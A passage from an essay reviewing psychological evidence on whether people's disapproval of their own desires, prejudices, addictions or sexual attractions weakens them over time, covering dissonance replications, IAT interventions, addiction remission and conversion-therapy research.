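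On either view, this is weaker evidence against the filter claim than it looks. The students could not defend their aversion to incest, but they did not come to disapprove of it, and most were probably glad to have it. A filter that removes unendorsed values would therefore not remove it. The interviews do show that defeating someone's reasons for a value need not change whether she endorses it, so any process that starts by arguing against people's values may never lead them to disapprove of those values.

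In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders and with different wording. Philosophers should be better than students at this kind of thinking, but the order of the cases affected their answers as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were no smaller for these participants, for experts on the problem, or for people who had reported a settled opinion about it beforehand.

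Presumably nearly all philosophers would reject letting the order of two questions decide whether it is permissible to kill someone, yet reflecting did not remove this influence. But an order effect isn't a value, since nobody has a lasting desire to agree with whichever case came first. The participants also could not notice the influence while it was affecting them, because each saw the cases in only one order. A smoker, by contrast, knows that she has a craving and can disapprove of it. If the filter works only on values that people notice, the experiment did not test it. The experiment does make Ruthenis's example of the spider-lover more credible, because even experts who are thinking carefully can reach different conclusions from the same cases depending on which they see first.

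### When approval follows behaviour

People may also change what they approve of to fit what they have already done. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that people find it unpleasant to notice that two of their thoughts conflict, and that they look for ways to relieve the discomfort. A smoker who believes that smoking is foolish can do this by quitting, but it may be easier to decide that smoking is not so foolish.

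Psychologists have often tested this using induced compliance. They ask participants to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. They tell half that the choice is entirely theirs and simply instruct the others to write it. According to the theory, those who had no choice can excuse themselves, so those who chose freely should feel more discomfort and move their opinions further towards the essay. In a 1983 study with ten people in each condition, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations.

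*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most participants had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. Some of them were free to choose whether to do this, and others were given no choice. A third group freely chose to write about what the university should look into next. In nearly all the laboratories, students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

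Students in the free-choice conditions felt freer, but those who chose to argue for higher fees ended up no more favourable to them than those told to do so. The study was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the one in 1983. Students who had argued for higher fees were still more favourable to them than those who had written on the neutral topic, so writing the arguments seemed to change opinions whether or not people felt responsible for writing them. They may have found some of their own arguments persuasive, or wanted to appear consistent on a questionnaire that came straight after the essay.

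The failure of the choice effect removes some of the best-known evidence for the theory's explanation of why people bring their opinions into line with what they have said. They can still do so, but there is now much less support for the idea that they do it to escape discomfort over a free choice. Typing about tuition fees for five minutes is also very unlike living with a craving for thirty years. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. Those settings are closer to the smoker's, because a conscript may spend a year or more doing something he would never have chosen.

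In a study published in 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with moral principles or with statements about current political issues. When they turned the page, a hidden patch of paper on the back of the clipboard lifted away two of the statements, revealing versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings didn't change, so someone who had agreed that a practice was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their answers.

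Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. The researchers call this "choice blindness". The participants' arguments were often fluent and specific, though some people may have been too polite to object or too embarrassed to admit that they had misread a question.

Strandberg and colleagues later used a similar method with political opinions, then measured those opinions again. In their 2018 report, people who had accepted a false answer moved towards it, and a difference remained a week later. The change was larger when the researchers had asked people to explain the answer. Reflecting on a value usually means giving reasons for it, and here giving reasons helped to establish an opinion that the person had never held. In the same way, a smoker whose friends keep asking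 why she enjoys smoking could argue herself into endorsing it.

The sleight-of-hand experiment also suggests that the filter claim is hard to test, because the researcher has to know which values a person disapproves of. If many people will defend either side of a moral question depending on which answer they think they gave, one questionnaire is not enough to identify an unendorsed value. The researcher would need to ask several times, in different words and on different days, and include only people who kept giving the same answer.

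### What short experiments cannot show about erosion

None of these studies started with people who wanted to lose a value. The meat experiments came closest, but the researchers asked students whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether they planned to avoid it and whether they should feel guilty about it. A student could answer yes to all three and still be glad that she likes bacon. She would resemble Watson's celibate, who sees some good in what he gives up. To test the filter claim, the researchers would also have had to ask whether she wished she didn't like bacon, and then measure how much she liked it before the class and several months after. They could have measured this by how much she enjoyed a bite or how hard she would work to get one.

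The students discussed meat on campus, and the receipts came from campus restaurants, so the results may not show how they ate elsewhere. If they had learned to inhibit an appetite in the way that Bouton's animals learned to inhibit a response, they might have gone back to their old eating habits when they went home for the holidays. A student whose taste for meat had eroded should eat less of it at home as well. No one has checked whether this happens, and the voucher result gives some reason to wonder whether it does.

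Slow erosion would be very hard to detect in a study this short. Suppose that disapproval reduces a craving's strength by 2% each month. The craving would halve in just under three years and be practically gone after thirty years. But after one month, the average craving in a group of smokers would have dropped only from 60 out of 100 to 58.8. If smokers typically differ from the average by about 20 points, that is a change of 0.06 of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing final scores, a researcher would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups. That total is more than twice the number of people in Vaidis and colleagues' main analysis. Measuring everyone at the start as well would reduce the number needed, but we could still infer very little about what happens over a lifetime from a month-long study that found no change.

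Researchers also choose values they have some hope of changing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues picked meat-eating partly because they expected Californian students to have varied and unstable opinions about it. The students had also formed their habits over only eighteen or twenty years, and many were buying their own meals for the first time. A man of fifty who disapproves of his temper, or of his contempt for people poorer than himself, has had much longer to practise it and would be unlikely to lose much of it in a fifty-minute discussion.

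## Prejudices that people reject but still show

Unlike the experiments on reflection, research on prejudice often starts with people who want to lose a value. Many people sincerely believe that race should make no difference to how they treat a stranger, yet feel slightly more on edge when the stranger is black. They wish they didn't feel this unease, rather than considering it reasonable but outweighed by other considerations. If it is a lasting tendency to avoid people, it is therefore an unendorsed value in the full sense.

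In the 1980s, psychologists began documenting prejudice in people who said they rejected it. *Systemic racism* recounts that Americans who claimed to have no racial animus still showed negative attitudes towards black people. The psychologist Patricia Devine accepts that some of them may have been paying lip service to equality, but thinks this explanation is unfair to many others. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Empowering people to break the prejudice habit*, she explains that children hear stereotypes so often that the stereotypes become default ways of thinking, and remain even if the person later questions them. If she is right, disapproving of a prejudice does not by itself remove it, though it may give someone a reason to work on it.

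### Guilt about one's own reactions

In 1991, Devine, Margo Monteith and two colleagues published research in which participants described how they should react in various situations and how they actually would. A man might say that he shouldn't feel uncomfortable if a black passenger sat next to him on a bus, but that he would, a little. Many participants expected to fall short of their own standards. Those who rejected prejudice most firmly felt guilty and criticised themselves when they did, whereas more prejudiced people tended to feel a vaguer discomfort.

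Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, used a shorter version with students who were not black. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more bias, the students' answers averaged 1.65 for how they should react and 2.45 for how they would.

Guilt about a prejudiced reaction is a useful sign that a person really disapproves of it, because someone merely repeating the accepted opinion would have less reason to feel guilty. But a single measurement of the gap between how people react and how they think they should react doesn't show whether the reaction has weakened.

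Monteith later proposed how guilt could help. Suppose a man in a shop assumes that a black customer works there. He realises his mistake, feels guilty, and thinks back over what led to it. He comes to associate the situation and his hasty assumption with guilt. In a similar situation later, these "cues for control" make him hesitate, which gives him time to respond differently. *Effects of Promotion and Compunction Interventions on Real Intergroup Interactions* describes some experiments in which Monteith used false feedback to make people believe they had shown a prejudiced reaction.

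Her account explains how disapproval can affect behaviour through suppression. The man still makes the assumption but learns to catch it. With practice he may catch it without effort. *Tolerance by Surprise* cites research in which people motivated to avoid negative stereotypes came to suppress them automatically. An observer could easily mistake this for erosion, unless she saw the man somewhere unfamiliar, without the cues that usually help him catch the assumption. *Toleration and prejudice‐reduction* describes a similar theory of prejudice, the justification–suppression model, in which egalitarian beliefs and social norms inhibit the expression of antipathy without reducing the antipathy itself.

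Shard theory suggests that guilt might also weaken the biased assumption itself. A perfect veto would leave no biased thought for a bad experience to weaken, but the man in the shop has the thought and then feels bad about it. Guilt might also make him avoid black people so that he never has to feel it, and then he would have no pleasant encounters to contradict his unease. *Effects of Promotion and Compunction Interventions on Real Intergroup Interactions* found that inducing strong guilt harmed real encounters between members of different groups.

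### How an Implicit Association Test works

Some people don't know how they would react to the passenger on the bus, and others would rather not say. Psychologists therefore developed implicit measures, which infer an evaluation from how someone performs a task instead of asking for it. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences* reports a search that found 3,795 peer-reviewed publications on it by October 2024.

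Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, used a short version with five blocks. A student sits at a keyboard with one finger on a left-hand key and another on a right-hand key, and sorts faces and words as quickly and accurately as she can:

1. For 16 faces, she presses left for black people and right for white people.
2. For 16 words, she presses left for bad words and right for good ones.
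3. For 32 faces and words in alternation, she presses left for a black face or a bad word, and right for a white face or a good word.
4. For 24 faces, the sides are reversed, with white on the left and black on the right.
5. For another 32 faces and words, she presses left for a white face or a bad word, and right for a black face or a good word.

Other students do the two pairings in the opposite order, in case the order affects their speed. A student's score, called *D*, is roughly the difference between her average response times in the third and fifth blocks, divided by the standard deviation of her response times. If she averages 700 milliseconds in the third block and 850 in the fifth, with a standard deviation of 300, her score is 150/300, or 0.5. A positive score means she was faster when white faces shared a key with good words. Researchers call this an implicit preference for white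 people.

The students in the second of Lai and colleagues' two studies had an average IAT score of 0.57 at the start. They also said that avoiding prejudice was personally important to them, averaging 5.65 out of 7 on a scale of this motivation. But the correlation between motivation and initial IAT scores was only −0.09, so the students who cared most about not being prejudiced scored barely lower than the others. If disapproval steadily weakened the associations the test is meant to measure, we would expect a stronger correlation, unless the test is too noisy to reveal it.

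### Changes that fade within days

Lai's group had earlier compared 17 ways of lowering these scores, in *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014). Eight worked when the researchers tested people immediately afterwards. Asking people to consider egalitarian values, the method closest to reflective disapproval, generally did not work.

For the 2016 paper, Lai and colleagues took the eight successful methods and added a sham, in which they taught students to fake the test by slowing down and speeding up in the right places. They then measured whether the effects lasted. The larger of their two studies had 5,295 students from 17 American universities. These are the average scores for five of its ten groups:

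| What students did | Before | Straight after | About two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Imagined a black man rescuing them from a white attacker | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Planned to think "good" whenever they saw a black face | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Read and wrote about the benefits of multiculturalism | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Learned how to fake the test | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

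By the second session, no group differed reliably from the students who had done nothing. The group with the plan came closest, but the researchers thought its small advantage was probably due to chance because they had run so many comparisons. Students who returned sooner showed no more benefit than those who returned later, so the effects had probably faded within about a day.

The sham lowered scores more than any real method did, presumably without changing anyone's associations. A lower score straight after an intervention is therefore poor evidence of erosion. Several of the real methods also included instructions on what to think during the test. Students who had read about multiculturalism, for example, were told to think "Black = Good", much as Feinberg's participants were told to reappraise their disgust. Two days later, without the instruction, most of the effect was gone.

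These interventions took minutes, and the students had been learning racial associations since childhood, so it would have been surprising if many of the effects had lasted. The interventions also left students' stated racial preferences unchanged.

### Training people to break the habit

Devine designed a longer intervention for people who want to change. It treats prejudice as a habit that a person can break with enough motivation, awareness and effort. Participants learn about unintended bias and its consequences, receive their IAT score, and practise five strategies: replacing a stereotyped thought when they notice it, imagining people who contradict the stereotype, looking for information about the individual, taking that person's perspective, and seeking more contact with black people.

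Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, tested the training on 91 students. The trained students' IAT scores fell and stayed lower for up to eight weeks, while the control group's did not fall. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* calls this lasting reduction unprecedented and says nobody has matched it since.

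The larger trial in 2017 did not reproduce the earlier result. Forscher and colleagues assigned 292 students to the training or to a control group that received only their IAT scores, then invited them to retake the test every other day for two weeks. Scores in both groups fell by about 0.011 a day, or 0.15 in total, from a starting average of 0.35. The earlier result may have been a fluke. But students get better at a test with practice, which may have lowered everyone's scores enough to hide a real effect of the training.

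The trial was also a weak test of sustained effort. Students reported using the strategies about nine times in total over two weeks, and less often as the days passed. For each strategy, the most common number of uses was zero. Students who used the strategies more did not show larger falls in IAT scores. A student's scores did tend to be slightly lower when they had been meeting black people more often than usual. This is only a correlation, and one of many the researchers examined, but it fits the idea that a learned reaction weakens through experiences that contradict it.

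The training did change students' opinions. Trained students became more concerned about discrimination than the control group and were more likely to describe biased behaviour as wrong. Two years later, the researchers invited everyone to take a seemingly unrelated survey about a student newspaper, which included an essay arguing that racial stereotypes are useful. Among the 77 people who completed the survey, 79% of the trained group posted a comment disagreeing with the essay, compared with 48% of the control group. In their private ratings, both groups disagreed with it about equally.

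So the training may have made people more willing to act on a value they already endorsed. It did not clearly weaken the reaction they rejected, and only 39 people took the IAT at the two-year follow-up, too few to show whether that reaction had weakened later. *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, a small pilot study of a different intervention for clinicians, had a similarly modest result. Before the intervention, 29 of 36 clinicians showed a preference for white adult faces, and three months afterwards 28 did. The number with a strong preference fell from 13 to 8, so some clinicians' preferences may have weakened without disappearing.

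### Whether lower scores change behaviour

Researchers often tried to change implicit scores in the hope of changing behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether behaviour did change. The studies covered addiction and other problems as well as prejudice. Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered implicit scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, and procedures that gave people a goal, such as responding without bias, lowered them by 0.29. Even these small effects may be overestimates, because studies with unimpressive results seemed to be missing from the literature.

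The effects on behaviour were smaller still, about 0.10 of a standard deviation when an association was directly weakened. In the 63 samples with enough data, the researchers tested whether the change in implicit scores could explain the change in behaviour, and found no evidence that it did. They warn that poor measurement could have hidden a connection, but the result does not support the idea that lowering a person's implicit score removes a cause of her behaviour.

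In an earlier count cited by Lai and colleagues, only 22 of 585 studies had checked whether a change lasted beyond a single session. Nine found that it did, seven found that it didn't, and six had mixed results.

### Changes across whole populations

Implicit scores do change over longer periods. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed tests taken by volunteers on a public website. According to *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, they found that attitudes and stereotypes about race, gender and sexual orientation became more egalitarian over 13 years, but negative attitudes towards elderly and disabled people did not.

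The filter claim doesn't easily explain this contrast. Few people would approve of a dislike of disabled people in themselves, so if disapproval were enough to weaken an attitude, this one should have weakened too. In those years, people argued publicly about race and sexual orientation much more than about disability, and many had gay friends or relatives come out to them. New experiences and a shifting culture could explain why some attitudes changed and others didn't. Disapproval may still have contributed indirectly, by leading people to campaign for new laws or make different television programmes.

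The trends also come from different volunteers each year, so they can show that the average score fell, but not that any particular person's reaction weakened after she rejected it.

### What the scores measure

Psychologists still dispute what the IAT measures, and all the evidence from the test depends on this. Ulrich Schimmack argues against treating it as a measure of a person's stable attitudes. Defenders have answered that attitudes arise from a person and a situation together. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack replies that leading researchers have themselves described attitudes as relatively stable, and that giving people feedback on their scores would be hard to justify if the scores merely reflected the situation in which they took the test. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers,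 concludes that the IAT predicts behaviour weakly and adds almost nothing to what people say about themselves.

Part of the problem is noise. In Lai and colleagues' second study, a student's score on one day was a poor guide to her score on another. The correlation between scores before the intervention and about two days after it was only 0.25, though the interventions and the shortened test may have reduced it.

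The test can still be used to compare groups despite its noise. De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* (2016) that a measure's reliability has no fixed relation to an experiment's power to detect an effect. A bathroom scale that is randomly wrong by a few kilograms could still show that 500 dieters had lost weight on average. Lai's second study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations at follow-up, and the same test had easily detected the immediate changes, so noise is not a good explanation for why those changes did not last.

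Noise in the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a better explanation for weak correlations. If the test's reliability is 0.25 and the motivation scale is perfectly reliable, correcting for noise changes the correlation between motivation and IAT scores from −0.09 to −0.09/√0.25, or −0.18, which is twice as large but still weak. Noise could also have hidden a link between implicit scores and behaviour in the meta-analysis.

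A more serious objection here is that the scores may reflect a person's culture more than her own evaluations. Someone who has seen hundreds of films with black criminals may find it easy to pair black faces with bad words, even if she has never disliked black people. Her score might then stay the same however thoroughly she reflected, because reflection would not erase what she had seen. An unchanged score would therefore be little evidence that values survive disapproval, and the population trends might be due to changes in films.

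*A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* takes the more conciliatory view that implicit tests and questionnaires measure behaviour under different conditions, and that neither kind of measure is inherently better. A timed test shows what people do when they are hurried and can't easily manage the impression they make. Whether that matters depends on how closely the test resembles the situations in which people discriminate.

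An association counts as a value, even in the wide sense, only if it steers choice. Making someone quicker to press a key is not enough. It might steer choice if it came from the same kind of learning that builds habits. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* discusses evidence that learning from reward may underlie implicit attitudes to social groups, and notes that a habit typically persists after it has stopped serving any goal the person values. Such a habit might lead a man to keep choosing the seat furthest from a black passenger, and it would be a first-order value whether or not he approved of it. But pairing faces with words quickly may be more like Masha's habit of sorting lunches into meat and dairy, which could remain after she had stopped caring about the rule.

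Devine's early questionnaires may therefore be better evidence than the IAT that people keep values they reject. Her participants expected to feel uncomfortable on the bus, and that discomfort could lead them to choose another seat, although we have only their own predictions that they would feel it.

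## Unwanted desires in daily life, addiction and sexual orientation

Devine's participants only predicted how they would feel on a bus. Researchers can measure desires more directly with experience sampling, in which they signal people at random times of day and ask what they want at that moment. This can show how strong a disapproved desire is when it arises. To learn whether such desires fade over years, we have to look at addiction and sexual orientation, where many people have opposed their desires for much of their lives.

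### What people want during an ordinary week

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a handheld device that signalled them seven times a day for a week. Their average age was 25, and about three quarters were students. At each signal, they reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour. They rated its strength from 0 to 7 and its conflict with their goals from 0 to 4, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

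The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink. About 47% of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42% of them. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist, but on only 17% of those they tried to resist. Even when they tried to resist a desire they called "irresistible", they gave in only about a quarter of the time. Suppression therefore seems to work fairly well in the moment.

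Hofmann and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.0003) between a desire's strength and how much it conflicted with people's goals, and the desires people resisted were no weaker than the ones they didn't. If years of disapproval had weakened desires, the conflicting ones should have been weaker than the rest. The researchers note that this doesn't support the idea that resisting a desire weakens it, though they would like to see studies that track changes in a desire's strength.

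But the result is weak evidence against the filter claim. A man who has completely lost his craving for cigarettes has nothing to report when the device signals, so the data contain only desires that have survived. People can also have a desire that conflicts with a goal without disapproving of the desire. Someone who wants a nap during a dull meeting doesn't wish to be a person who never feels sleepy.

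People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported slightly weaker desires and less conflict, and they resisted less often. Independent raters also judged the kinds of desire they reported less problematic. Hofmann's team suggest that such people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. For example, a woman with good habits may rarely want pastries because she doesn't walk past the bakery.

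Heavy drinking is close to a test of how people act without self-control. Participants who were very drunk acted on 55% of the desires they tried to resist, so those desires could still govern their behaviour when self-control failed. However, drunk participants also rated their desires as stronger, so the same desires might have been weaker had they been sober.

In a separate report on the same data, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average. But a smoker who lights up whenever she feels a slight urge gives a strong craving little time to develop, so the average is a poor guide to what she would feel after a week without cigarettes.

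A week of reports also can't show whether giving in to a desire strengthens it, which was an assumption of the toy model of starvation. *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship between daily self-control failures and addictive behavior* used a similar method over six years, with 331 people giving daily reports at the start and 170 at the end. In exploratory analyses, people who more often acted on conflicted desires for potentially addictive things later consumed larger quantities, but they did not consume them more often or have more symptoms of addiction. This is at most a hint that giving in strengthens desire, since the amount people consume doesn't directly measure how much they want it.

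### Goals people want and goals they feel they must pursue

Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues (2015) asked in *Saying "No" to Temptation* whether temptation depends on why a person holds the goal that opposes it. A "want-to" goal fits her interests and values, as when she eats well because she thinks health is important. A "have-to" goal comes from outside pressure or from guilt and shame, as when she diets to please her husband. People can pursue a goal for both reasons. Want-to motivation is close to reflective endorsement, but the person endorses the goal and may not disapprove of the desire that competes with it.

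The first of their four studies involved 69 students who were trying to eat healthily. The students briefly saw a picture of food, followed by a Chinese character, and rated how pleasant the character was. None of them could read Chinese, and people's feelings about the picture tend to affect their ratings of the character. Students with more want-to motivation gave lower ratings to characters that followed pictures of cake, ice cream and other unhealthy food. Students with more have-to motivation did not, and if anything rated those characters slightly higher.

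The second study, of 137 students, used an Implicit Association Test with fruit and snacks. The researchers used the students' mistakes to separate their liking for snacks from their control over it. When "snack" and "good" share a key, a student can press the right key either because she is following the instructions or because she likes snacks. When "snack" and "bad" share a key, her liking leads her to make a mistake. Let *C* be the probability that she controls her response, and *A* the probability that liking decides it when control fails. Then:

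- the probability of a correct response when "snack" is paired with "good" is *C* + *A*(1 − *C*);
- the probability of a mistake when "snack" is paired with "bad" is *A*(1 − *C*).

Subtracting the second from the first gives *C*. If a student is right 93% of the time in the first task and wrong 13% of the time in the second, *C* is 0.80 and *A* is 0.13/0.20, or 0.65. These values match the averages in the study.

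Want-to motivation was associated with a lower *A* but not with a higher *C*. Students who had made healthy eating their own goal seemed to like snacks less, but were no better at controlling that liking. Erosion would produce this pattern, whereas we would expect suppression to raise *C*. The difference was small. Each extra point of want-to motivation on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop of about 0.05 in *A*, and the margin of error only just excluded zero.

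In the third study, 344 students each named three goals for the term. They reported fewer obstacles and more progress, but no more effort, on the goals they wanted for themselves. For have-to goals they reported more effort and more obstacles, and the effects of the two on progress seemed to cancel out.

The fourth study used experience sampling with 140 students, who rated how much each desire conflicted with each of four personal goals. Want-to goals again met with less temptation than have-to goals. But the researchers calculated temptation by multiplying a desire's strength by its conflict with the goal, so a goal could get a low score either because the desires opposing it were weak or because the student saw little conflict. For example, a student who loves her course may not see an hour of television as conflicting with it.

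Of the studies we have, the first two come closest to showing erosion in people. They measured the pull of a temptation instead of what people did about it, and they linked a weaker pull to a goal the person endorsed. Avoidance can't easily explain the results, because everyone saw the same pictures or words. The second study also made better control an unlikely explanation.

All four studies were correlational, however, and Milyavskaya and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way. Students who find cake very tempting may eat healthily only because they feel they must, while those who never cared much for cake can easily adopt healthy eating as a goal of their own. Nobody measured how much the students liked snacks before they adopted the goal.

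Even if want-to goals reduce temptation, the effect may last only as long as the goal does. Milyavskaya's team cite laboratory research in which an active goal made people pay less attention to things that competed with it. If that explains the reduced temptation, a student who gave up the goal might like snacks as much as ever within a month. Researchers could check this by testing students again after they had stopped trying to eat well.

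The contrast between the two kinds of goal also suggests that the source of disapproval matters. A smoker may disapprove of her craving because she cares about her health, or because her family makes her ashamed of it. If these correlations are causal, disapproval out of concern for her health might weaken the craving, while disapproval out of shame might make it more troublesome.

### How people stop being addicted

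Frankfurt's unwilling addict always takes the drug, but most real people with addictions eventually stop. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, uses this fact to argue that addiction is a pattern of bad choices rather than a compulsion. His main evidence is Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' analysis of a national survey of more than 42,000 American adults. Half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine were in remission within four years of becoming dependent. The figure was six years for marijuana and 16 for alcohol.

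Each year, a roughly constant share of those still dependent went into remission, however long they had been dependent. If half of a group goes into remission in *h* years, the yearly chance of remission is 1 − 2^(−1/*h*), which is about 16% for cocaine, 11% for marijuana and 4% for alcohol.

If years of disapproval gradually weakened a craving, we might expect a person's yearly chance of remission to rise. This may be happening even when the rate for the whole group is constant, because the people who find it easiest to stop leave the group first. If each person's chance stayed the same, the group's rate would fall as the harder cases came to dominate it. But weaker cravings may not be the reason for any individual rise, since these people are also getting older and taking on jobs and families.

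Heyman reports that people often say they quit because they wanted to be better parents, to make their own parents proud or to stop embarrassing their families. Money and fear of the courts also play a part. Professional help cannot explain most of these recoveries, since only 16% of those currently dependent were in treatment. *Long-term courses of alcohol dependence*, a German review, similarly finds that 66–78% of alcohol-dependent people who use neither therapy nor a self-help group recover. So a person's other values can be enough to end an addiction. But a father who quits for his daughter's sake may still want the drug as much as before but care about her more.

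Others doubt that the surveys identify addiction reliably. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, cite a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Because the question covered their whole lives, everyone diagnosed the first time should have been diagnosed again, but in a community sample only about 65% of the men and 30% of the women were. Some people who appear to have recovered may therefore never have been addicted. Heilig and colleagues add that the remission analysis left out opioids, and that close to 10% of people with alcohol dependence never recovered during the survey. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* argues that evidence from clinics is biased the other way, because doctors there mostly see the hardest cases.

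Remission also means different things for different people. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* describes American adults who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. A quarter were still dependent, another 27% had some remaining problems, and 18% no longer drank. The other 30% or so drank without symptoms, though some drank heavily enough to risk a relapse. Someone can therefore recover from alcohol dependence and still enjoy a glass of wine with dinner. The diagnostic criteria behind these figures didn't include craving, which American psychiatrists added in 2013.

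### Craving after people stop

In a 2011 study, Gillinder Bedi and colleagues paid smokers to stop for up to 35 days. Pictures and other reminders of smoking produced more craving after 35 days than after seven. In the toy model, a craving that faded by 2% a day would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.49 between day 7 and day 35. These smokers were not trying to quit, so the experiment did not test the effect of disapproval. But it suggests that, for at least the first month, going without cigarettes may not weaken a person's response to reminders of them.

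Muhammad Parvaz, Scott Moeller and Rita Goldstein reported a similar pattern for cocaine in 2016. They recorded the brain activity of 76 people with cocaine addiction who had abstained for two days to a year. Those who had abstained longer said they craved cocaine less. But brain responses to pictures of cocaine were stronger at one and six months than in the first week, and weaker again at a year. The study mostly compared different people at each stage, so those who lasted a year may have been unusual from the start. The brain response also reflects how much a picture holds someone's attention, which is not quite the same as wanting what it shows. Even so, the difference between reported craving and brain response is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

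Over longer periods, craving seems to fade for many people but doesn't always disappear. John Hughes surveyed former smokers online and found in 2010 that many who had been abstinent for over a year still had occasional cravings, though strong ones were uncommon. Some of these cravings may have weakened, while others may have become inhibited and returned only in certain places, but the survey data are not enough to distinguish the two.

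The sociologist Lee Robins's study of American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam shows how much surroundings matter. About half used heroin again after returning home, but only about 12% became addicted again within three years. They had left behind the war, the cheap heroin and the friends they had used it with, and most had not used it before going to Vietnam. Research on extinction raises the question of whether their cravings would have returned if they had gone back.

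None of these studies compared people who disapproved of their addiction with equally addicted people who didn't, so if their cravings faded, we can't tell how much of that was due to disapproval rather than to age or new surroundings.

### Attempts to change sexual orientation

Same-sex attraction is not an illness or a fault, and the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. It is relevant here because many people have sincerely disapproved of their own same-sex attractions, often because of their deepest convictions, and have spent years trying to lose those attractions.

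In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association published a review of research from 1960 to 2007 on attempts to change sexual orientation. Some early experiments used aversion therapy, in which therapists paired erotic pictures with electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. The task force concluded that people generally still experienced same-sex attraction afterwards, and it found no sound evidence that they became more attracted to the other sex. Some people were less physically aroused by sexual material of every kind.

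The task force distinguished a person's orientation, meaning her attractions, from her "sexual orientation identity", meaning how she understands and describes herself. Some people stopped calling themselves gay, or stopped having same-sex relationships, while their attractions continued. In this report's terms, they suppressed their attractions without eroding them. Participants also reported harm, including depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The task force could not say how often these harms occurred because it found few rigorous studies, particularly of more recent programmes.

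John Dehlin and colleagues surveyed 1,612 current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints who had experienced same-sex attraction. In their 2015 report, at least 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change their orientation, usually by several methods and for many years. Private and religious efforts were the most common, and participants rated them the least effective and most damaging. Almost nobody reported becoming exclusively heterosexual. The sample was not random, and people who had given up trying to change may have been more willing to answer. But it included hundreds of people who had disapproved of their own attraction strongly enough to try for years to change it.

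Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse reported more success with a very different sample, people who had joined Christian ministries to change their sexual orientation. In 2011, they reported that after six or seven years, 23% of those still taking part described themselves as successfully converted to heterosexuality, though most of this group still felt some same-sex attraction. Another 30% were living chastely and found their attractions less troubling, and 20% had accepted a gay identity. The study had no comparison group, relied on self-reports, and lost about a third of its original participants.

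People who badly want an attraction to disappear have a motive to believe it has. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer interviewed 200 people who said their sexual orientation had changed, and concluded in 2003 that some of them really had changed. In 2012 he apologised for the study, because he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were credible.

The evidence on harm has grown since the 2009 review. In 2020, John Blosnich and colleagues reported on 1,518 American adults who were not heterosexual, about 7% of whom had experienced efforts to change their orientation. That group had roughly twice the odds of having considered suicide compared with the others, even after adjusting for adverse childhood experiences. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the data and argued that many had been suicidal before the efforts to change their orientation began. The order matters, and a survey that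 relies on memory is a poor way to establish it. In 2021, the American Psychological Association reviewed the wider evidence and again concluded that these efforts put people at risk of harm and had not been shown to work.

Many people's disapproval of their same-sex attractions changed, rather than the attractions themselves. Exodus International, for decades the best-known Christian organisation offering help to change sexual orientation, closed in 2013. Its president, Alan Chambers, had said the year before that almost no one he had met through this work had changed their orientation. He apologised to those Exodus had hurt and acknowledged that his own same-sex attractions had continued. Some of Dehlin's participants said that the main benefit of trying to change was coming to accept their attractions.

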